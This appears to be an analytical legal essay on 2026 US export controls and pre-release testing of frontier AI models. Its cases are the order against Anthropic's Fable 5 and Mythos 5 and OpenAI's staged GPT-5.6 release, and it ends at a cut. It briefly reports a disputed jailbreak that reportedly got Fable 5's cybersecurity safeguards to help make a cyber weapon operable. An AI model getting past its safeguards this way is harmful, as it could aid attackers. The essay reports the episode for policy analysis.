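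One obstacle is the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using IEEPA to control "informational materials" such as books and films. The text a model produces looks much more like informational material than like a bank transfer. The model itself is harder to classify because it is also a tool, and no court has decided the question. A larger obstacle for pre-deployment testing is that IEEPA requires a foreign interest. It might cover a customer in Shanghai, but there may be no foreign transaction to regulate if the government wants to test a model before Americans use it. Ball and Frazier briefly dismissed IEEPA, along with the Communications Act of 1934, as a basis for compulsory review, and they seem right if the testing duty is purely domestic.

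### The order of 12 June

The administration turned to export law instead. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls under the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can impose a control by publishing a rule or by sending an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export licence. The letter takes effect at once and without public comment.

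Before June 2026, BIS had used these letters in AI mainly to keep advanced chips from China. Nvidia had received some, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that the letters usually concerned specific buyers and often came before broader public restrictions.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a limited group. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with safeguards that blocked cybersecurity tasks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the AI Security Institute and several private organisations had already tested those safeguards by agreement, joining the company's own staff in attacking them for thousands of hours in total. No tester had found a universal jailbreak,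 a method of getting past a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report published by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

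In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, as well as any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign staff, even those in its American offices. It did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for every customer.

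Lutnick cited two legal grounds, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, from the 2018 act, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

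### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Lutnick had given no reasons, so the government's case came from other people. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5 that made a cyber weapon operable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, whose account appears in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order.

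Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. As the company understood it, the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

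A published test could settle much of this dispute, but Commerce did not publish one. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". That isn't very reassuring, since an attacker can use the same answers. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is the better argument, because removing Fable 5 protected very little if a rival model that stayed on the market could do the same thing.

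The government reportedly had no plans to place similar controls on comparable models. It had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, when the Department of War labelled the company a supply chain risk. The department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but outsiders have no good way to rule that out when one company receives a secret letter that gives no reasons.

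### How the order ended

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June, after daily talks, Lutnick wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports. Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic also regained access, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", a phrase Lutnick did not explain in the letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

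Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and address them;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The second commitment required Anthropic to cooperate with the government on models it had not yet built as a condition of selling one it had, even though the June executive order had described such cooperation as voluntary.

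Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said this work was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI. If the order was based on CAISI's assessment, then a unit that tests models only with developers' permission supplied the grounds for a compulsory order.

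Kessler also said that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter.

This answers only part of what Congress had asked. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. The act mentions informing a person that a licence is required as one form of interim control, which helps Commerce. But it provides for those controls on technologies identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period. If Commerce had relied on this provision alone, Kessler's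 testimony would come close to an admission that the department had skipped a step. The order's best chance in court was therefore the second ground, the rule about military intelligence.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Either ground works only if there is an export to control. The government never published its reasoning, but its argument probably needs four premises:

1. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are technology that the export rules cover.
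2. Letting someone use a model over the internet "releases" that technology. (In export law, to release a technology is to reveal it to someone, which has nothing to do with launching a product.)
3. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export, even inside the United States.
4. The risk is serious and general enough to require a licence for every foreign person.

The first premise is sound if "the model" means its weights. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export law, because anyone who has them can run a copy. Export law can cover the weights even though they are intangible. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that the encryption disputes of the 1990s settled that export controls can cover code. But Lutnick's letter named the models and not their weights. Mayer Brown adds that the law defines technology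 as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and that the letter did not identify any such item.

A Biden-era regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, had put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. The military intelligence rule can still apply to unlisted items. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could also have invoked an exemption for software that is already widely available. This defence seems weak because, although hundreds of millions of people could use Anthropic's service, the company had never given them the software that runs it.

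The argument is most likely to fail at its second premise. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights, architecture and source code stay on the provider's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, BIS also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls as long as no technology or source code was transferred.

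The House of Representatives also seems to have thought that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter. The House vote is weaker evidence than the bureau's own opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

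Commerce's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. A developer who trains on Fable 5's answers to a huge number of questions can reproduce some of its abilities, and Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this to its models. On this view, access gradually transfers the technology to users.

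Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a model's answers to object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. Giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source. By the same reasoning, Harvard Law Review argues, a model's answer should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

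The comparison is incomplete because the exclusion applies only inside the United States, and sending object code abroad can still be an export. It therefore helps a foreign engineer in San Francisco more than a customer in Paris, whose best argument rests on the cloud opinions. A simpler reply is that distillation takes a great many queries, so it might justify a licence for customers who query a model in bulk, but hardly for a person who asks Fable 5 to correct an essay. Distillation also has little to do with the reported reason for the order, a jailbreak.

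The third premise is much safer. Lawyers call the release of controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. The 2018 act includes such releases in its definition of an export. For Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, the first three premises probably all hold. A control limited to the weights would therefore have had a firm legal basis, but it would not have affected ordinary customers. Rozenshtein points out that it could also have kept some of the researchers needed to fix the problem from accessing the weights.

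The fourth premise greatly stretches the military intelligence rule, which concerns a short list of countries, while the order covered people from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' capabilities provided a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls the order's worldwide reach unprecedented. The government could answer that a ban limited to China would fail because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from France under a false name. This is a fair point about Fable 5, which anyone could sign up for, but it is much less convincing about Mythos 5, which only a limited group could use, or about a Canadian on Anthropic's staff.

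### Treating the answers as the export

Rozenshtein suggests that the government could get around the second premise by treating the model's output, rather than the model, as the controlled technology. The regulations already cover some equipment and software for carrying out cyberattacks, and they define technology to include information needed to develop or use such items. If Fable 5 writes working attack code for someone abroad, that code may be controlled technology, and the user has clearly received it.

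This is the most promising theory for the government, but it doesn't fit the order that Lutnick issued. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter restricted the models themselves without identifying the controlled items that their answers would help anyone build. Also, answers that a model has not yet given are at most the kind of potential access that BIS excluded in 2016.

The theory would fit a narrower order that required a licence to give foreign persons working attack code but did not cover essays and recipes. A developer could obey such an order by filtering answers. To justify cutting off all access, the government would then have to show that the filters were too weak, which was the fact in dispute in June.

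On the public record, Commerce probably had authority over the weights and perhaps over some dangerous answers, but probably not over all foreign use of the models. Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, thought the legal framework at least "facially plausible". The letter's broad claim of authority made the government's position harder to defend.

### The major questions doctrine after the tariff case

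A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court held that a power to "waive or modify" the rules of student aid programmes did not let the government cancel $430 billion of student debt. The wording could perhaps have allowed it, but the Court did not believe that Congress would have made such a decision in such unclear terms.

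On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, a case about tariffs that President Trump had imposed under IEEPA. Six justices held that the act's power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to tax imports. They disagreed about why, and that split affects how the doctrine might apply to AI.

| Justices | Does IEEPA authorise tariffs? | View of the major questions doctrine |
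|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, and the government lacks clear authorisation |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because ordinary reading of the statute is enough |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It should not apply to statutes about foreign affairs |

Only three justices therefore relied on the doctrine in this case, so it was not the Court's basis for striking down the tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts's argument is still the best guide to how a challenger would use it. Roberts pointed out that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half century, that the power claimed was unlimited in amount and duration, and that the sums at stake were enormous. He also rejected an exception for emergencies.

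Much of this fits the Anthropic order. Commerce had never treated access to a model as an export, and the order applied worldwide until further notice. Mayer Brown warned that the same reasoning could extend to any company that sells AI products through the cloud.

But an export order differs from a tariff in two ways that favour the government. First, the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress alone, and Roberts relied heavily on that. He refused a foreign affairs exception for tariffs but left open how the Supreme Court might treat "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". Second, Congress plainly gave Commerce a power to control exports, so the dispute is about how far that power goes.

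The doctrine would probably not decide an export case. Three justices would exempt foreign affairs from it, three did not need it in February, and the other three have left themselves room to decide either way. Anthropic's side would do better to argue, as Kagan did about tariffs, that the ordinary meaning of the words is enough, since "release" does not normally mean letting someone ask a model a question.

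A compulsory testing regime for American users would be more vulnerable in court. If a president used the Defense Production Act to require government approval of every frontier model, the foreign affairs argument would mostly not apply. Six justices (Roberts, Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett) applied the major questions doctrine to a domestic programme in the student debt case. A duty only to report test results, which costs companies far less, would be easier to defend.

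### The lawsuit that no court decided

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion claimed that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. That argument has an obvious difficulty, because the Berman Amendment's protection for such materials limits IEEPA, and Commerce had acted under a different statute.

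Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of the company's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The suit ended without a ruling on that question. An order that lasts less than three weeks can do a great deal of damage and end before a judge rules on it, and Congress has also limited judicial review of export decisions.

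BIS has since found a less contentious way to regulate remote use, at least for hardware. On 19 November it brought into force a rule on data centres that rent out advanced chips. The rule requires a licence when chips go into data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the rule controls the chip, BIS does not have to claim that using a computer remotely is an export. The bureau's own *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as covering chips and servers and does not mention models.

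This method won't work for a model that runs on American servers, because nothing physical leaves the country. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary entry on its control list, with technical thresholds that every developer could read. That would avoid the secrecy of the June letter and its focus on one company. But BIS would still have to show that answering a foreigner's question is an export.

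## When a voluntary test is voluntary

If the developer agrees, the government can test a model or delay its release without an export rule or other statute. But companies sometimes agree because they fear what officials will do if they refuse. In June 2026, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI postponed the public launch of a new model at the White House's request. The White House says the decision was OpenAI's own, but critics on the left and the right say the company had little choice.

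### What consent requires

A company validly consents to an official request if it meets three conditions:

1. Known terms: the company knows what officials want, for how long, and what will follow from a good or bad result.
2. A tolerable alternative: the company could refuse and still carry on its business.
3. No threat: officials have not given the company reason to think they would punish a refusal.

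The third condition requires some way of telling threats from offers. In his essay *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick compared what someone proposes with what would happen in the normal course of events. Relative to that baseline, a threat would leave you worse off if you refused, while an offer would leave you better off if you accepted. CAISI would be making an offer if it promised security advice to companies that submit their models, whereas a cabinet secretary who hinted that a refusal would bring an export order would be making a threat.

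In hard cases, whether a test is voluntary depends on what counts as normal treatment. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models after the company promised to cooperate with the government on future ones. If the controls were lawful and justified, he was offering relief in return for a promise. If they were unlawful, he was requiring a promise for something Anthropic already had a right to, and that promise is poor evidence of consent. No court ruled on the controls, so it is hard to say which description is right.

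An official who tells a company that refusing a test may have unpleasant consequences is giving a warning rather than making a threat, provided the official doesn't control those consequences. For example, newspapers may criticise the company, or Congress may pass a law if too many companies refuse.

### The case for relying on agreement

Ball and Frazier's plan for a testing window of two or three weeks depends on warnings of this sort. They argue that no developer wants to read that it bypassed federal testing and that cyberattacks followed. In their example, a company releases a model with strong hacking skills days before the November elections, and politicians then blame it for tampering with the results. A test beforehand would make people less likely to believe the accusation. They also think a voluntary system is the developers' best chance of avoiding a compulsory one.

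In return, CAISI would judge models by published, objective tests, and the window would have a fixed length. The federal cybersecurity agency would guard what it learned as carefully as it guards reports from private security researchers. With these limits, the plan meets all three conditions: a developer would know the terms, lose a few weeks at most, and risk only bad publicity by refusing.

The White House describes its own practice similarly. According to Axios' *Scoop*, an official said in July that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing or meetings with government experts are voluntary. The official cited the June executive order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing.

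Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* suggests that large developers might agree to testing because working with the White House to decide who gets new models early can protect their lead over smaller rivals. The article contrasts the executive order with the administration's Compact for Higher Education, which was formally voluntary for universities but relied on threats over funding and visas. On this view, the large developers' consent may be genuine, but they cannot consent for their competitors or the public.

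### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was already discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with the administration when Anthropic withdrew its models in June. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, then asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

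Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The next day, Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to The Information.

The preview began on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that it was acting at the government's request. It argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The company had agreed because it thought this was "the strongest path to broader availability". Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

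It is unclear how much control the government had over the list of customers. OpenAI's announcement said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which sounds like giving notice. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company also described sending names to the government and getting feedback. In his memo, Altman referred to approval. About 20 organisations took part, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, but OpenAI did not name them. Nor has anyone said whether officials rejected a name, or what they would have done if OpenAI had ignored their feedback.

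CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI announced that night that it would go ahead. A White House official denied that there had been any approval or clearance: "No such permission is required or granted."

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on Thursday 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but did not say what the changes were, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). He also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work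 tool* reports. If the changes closed real security holes, they are the best evidence that the delay was worth it, but they could also have been trivial or had little to do with security.

OpenAI presented the staged release as a stopgap until the framework promised in the executive order was ready. But the White House had asked OpenAI to accept a waiting period between the partner release and the public one, and the order sets no such period.

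### Licensing in disguise?

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, and the libertarian Cato Institute usually disagree about regulation, but they reached nearly the same conclusion about this framework. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public, all without clear authority from Congress. It calls the framework voluntary "in name only" because the order against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer.

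The Cato Institute calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it is worse than an open one. A formal regulator has to make decisions on technical grounds, publish its reasons and hear appeals, and Congress can define its powers. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private, and the public learned about the alleged jailbreak from the press. Dean Ball and Frazier had published the plan for a voluntary window. Seven weeks later, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball also concluded that the executive order had created an involuntary approval regime in practice.

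The two think tanks disagree about what should replace the current system. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power with compulsory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Cato thinks an approval system like the one for drugs would be a mistake, but that it would be more predictable than the current system.

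The Center for American Progress also points out that, under secret rules, an administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. Still, the example is a good reason to worry more about officials approving customers than about officials testing models, because a test can at least produce a technical finding that another tester could check.

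Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before release, so the order against it does not quite support Cato's inference that companies which refuse to be tested will probably face retaliation. By the administration's account, Anthropic refused a later request to fix the model or withdraw it. The lesson for other developers was that undergoing a test gave them no protection, and that refusing to hold a model back could have serious consequences. While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI received a request to hold a model back. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI consented under an implicit threat than Cato's argument does. However, OpenAI had started working with officials before the order, so fear of a similar order cannot explain all of its cooperation.

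David Sacks objected for a different reason. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, he wrote on X that Trump had been right to adopt a pro-innovation strategy for winning the AI race, and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril". He opposed any restriction on access, so even a carefully drafted licensing statute would presumably not have satisfied him.

A delay of 13 days seems minor if the American lead is several months. In July the AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese open models matched the hacking abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. But Axios cites two other evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American systems in cybersecurity. If those are right, the delay kept a tool from defenders while attackers could get something similar elsewhere. Sacks's argument is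 also stronger against repeated delays of unknown length. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target."

The official account is correct about the law, since no rule required OpenAI to get permission, and so this was not strictly an approval regime. But officials obtained a delay, a say over customers, and changes to the product, which is much of what an approval regime would have given them. There is no public evidence of what they would have done if OpenAI had launched to everyone on 26 June, so it is unclear whether they also had a veto.

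OpenAI's consent was nonetheless defective, because the company did not know the terms. The government had published no standard for GPT-5.6 to meet, and Altman could only hope for a general release a couple of weeks later. Given what had just happened to its main rival, it is also doubtful that OpenAI had a tolerable alternative. "Voluntary" therefore overstates how freely OpenAI agreed, though "licensing" goes a little too far, since nobody has reported an explicit threat.

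Making the system more voluntary would not satisfy everyone. Another article in Just Security criticises the executive order because a voluntary regime cannot bind "the developer who would rather not be bound". If officials respect every refusal, they will miss the reckless developer they most need to test, but if they punish refusals, the system becomes compulsory without the limits that a statute would impose.

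### When a request becomes coercion in law

American courts have distinguished persuasion from coercion mostly in cases about speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a distributor lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about the lists, and he stopped selling the books. The commission had no power to ban anything, and the state argued that it was only giving advice. The Supreme Court held the scheme unconstitutional because people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution from public officers.

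In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, had privately offered to be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations at Lloyd's, the insurance market, if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment. An official may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it in order to suppress someone's speech. The Court discussed four factors that lower courts use to tell the difference, none of which is decisive alone: the official's wording and tone, their regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

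The wording and tone favour the government, since OpenAI and the White House both describe a request and Altman called the talks collaborative. But neither side has published the request or a record of Altman's conversation with Lutnick. Those records could matter, because the most damaging allegation in *Vullo* was about a private meeting.

**Regulatory authority.** Neither of the White House offices that made the request can fine a company or ban a product. Lutnick has much more power. Twelve days before he spoke to Altman, he had used his department's export powers to restrict Anthropic's models. His legal authority to do so was doubtful, but a company would still have had to withdraw its product while it challenged the restriction. This factor favours a finding of coercion.

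OpenAI said publicly that its participation was voluntary. But it also said that accepting the limits was the best way to reach a general release, which suggests it expected refusal to make that release slower or less certain. It may have feared an export order, or just a longer argument with officials. Its internal discussions might show which, but they are not public.

**Adverse consequences.** No official is reported to have told OpenAI what would happen if it refused. The Supreme Court does not require officials to state a threat explicitly, and everyone in the industry knew what had happened to Anthropic. But a court would probably want more evidence of a threat than another company's recent trouble. A single message linking the two cases would make coercion easier to show.

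On the public record, a claim of coercion would probably fail, mainly because nobody has shown that an official mentioned or hinted at a penalty. Whether the precedents apply at all is also uncertain, because both protect speech and the government says it was concerned about hacking, not about anything GPT-5.6 might say. *Bantam Books* is the closer match, since the commission there kept lawful material from buyers without a hearing or a judge's review. It would help OpenAI only if releasing a model counts as speech, which courts have not settled.

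OpenAI also had little reason to sue officials whose goodwill it needed. A customer left out of the preview might have sued instead, as the publishers did in *Bantam Books*. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by social media users who blamed officials for the removal of their posts, partly because the platforms might have removed the posts anyway. OpenAI's customers could have answered this objection more easily, because the company had announced that it was limiting access at the government's request. But they had only 13 days before the general release, after which there would have been no limit on access for a judge to lift.

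### Testing by agreement in Britain

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models by agreement, and no British statute lets it demand a model or block a release. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. Developers give it models before release and some access to how they build them. AISI called its 2025 work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations", and it has since announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft.

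Developers benefit from voluntary testing. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government press release, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that the work involves finding vulnerabilities with developers and fixing them before wide use. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in October 2025 that they had worked with AISI and CAISI to strengthen their safeguards. AISI can also confirm a developer's claims more credibly than the developer can, as it did for Mythos Preview. Because AISI cannot block a release, a company risks less by letting it test a model.

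Some British politicians want AISI to have more power. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that AISI's pre-release work had not prevented xAI's model Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. She added that even Steve Bannon now wanted compulsory vetting.

### The American request to go first

Britain's reliance on consent became a problem in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the refusal caused concern in the British government. The company suffered no reported penalty, which is usually a good sign that a scheme is voluntary, but it soon emerged that Anthropic might not have chosen freely.

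On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The two companies had released several models on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

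An administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners. The official noted that the developers are American and said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A short head start for the country's own defenders is a reasonable aim. But AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release in June, so any such policy had not previously made British testers wait until launch. The request also deprived the developers, and indirectly the Americans, of a second opinion from what Bloomberg calls the best-funded government body of its kind.

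The administration soon changed its mind. Reuters, citing the Telegraph, reported that developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the White House (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). On 12 October Narayan confirmed that pre-release testing would continue and said he was "very confident" of access to the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

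AISI has since obtained a pre-release version of at least one new model. Its December report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* includes a test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Some developers may not have resumed giving AISI early access. In a written answer to Parliament in January 2026, Narayan had declined to say which companies' models AISI had received, citing commercial and security sensitivities. If a developer stops cooperating again, the British public may learn of it only from the press.

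## Scope: which models, which dangers and which moment

Any government tester, whether it works at developers' invitation or under a statute, has to know what it may examine. That depends on four choices: which models the mandate covers, which dangers the testers look for, which event triggers a review, and what the reviewer may do with the result.

| Choice | If the mandate is too narrow | If the mandate is too broad |
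|---|---|---|
| Models | A model outside the definition does the same damage | Testers waste time on harmless models while developers wait |
| Dangers | Testers check for hacking and miss help with making a pathogen | Officials can object to almost anything, including opinions |
| Trigger | Testing begins after the developer has used the model for months | Every minor update needs a review |
| Measures | Testers find a serious danger and can only write a memo | Officials can hold up a product to extract unrelated concessions |

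The choices depend on one another. A mandate that covers hundreds of models does little harm if developers only have to fill in a form, but it could halt the industry if the government can also veto releases. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made all four choices in one letter to Anthropic. The letter covered two models, specified no danger, came after their release, and imposed one of the strongest measures available.

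### Compute, revenue or capability

Rules usually define a covered model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and several American states have since adopted the same number. The European Union applies its strictest duties from 10^25. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of these rules, uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI to show how many models each threshold covers. As of May 2026, Epoch listed three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more above 10^25.

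Claude Mythos Preview, the model that changed American policy, is not among the three, though it may belong there, since developers rarely publish their training compute and outsiders have to estimate it. But GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025 and is far less dangerous than Mythos, so the size of a training run is a poor guide to danger when comparing models from different years.

Compute thresholds also become outdated as training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that took 10^26 operations to train would have an equally dangerous counterpart two years later that took about 1.1 × 10^25, far below the American threshold and barely above the European one. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that such thresholds are likely to fail for reasons of this kind. *Training Compute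 Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends them for a more modest purpose, as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. That seems right, because before training starts developers know how much compute they will use but not how capable the model will be.

A revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance. California's frontier AI law imposes its main duties on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had at least $500 million in revenue the previous year. But a developer's revenue doesn't determine how dangerous its model is. A start-up also has less to lose in a lawsuit than Google does, so a revenue threshold exempts the companies that liability deters least. The threshold makes more sense for paperwork than for tests of dangerous abilities, which the government could pay for itself.

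Executive Order 14409 instead uses a classified threshold of cyber capability. Capability is a much closer measure of the danger, and this threshold would cover a cheap but powerful model. However, because the threshold is secret, developers cannot tell whether it covers their models, and officials have to test a model to determine whether it is subject to testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

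The sensible solution is to use two of these definitions in sequence. A published compute threshold, which officials lower as training becomes more efficient, would tell developers when to submit a model for a short screening test. The model's measured capability would then determine whether any further steps follow. Officials would also need a way to add an efficient model that falls below the threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model directly. A draft of California's law would have let the attorney general propose covering smaller developers, but only the legislature could have approved the change. CSIS calls this process slower but more democratic.

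### What is known of the August 2026 framework

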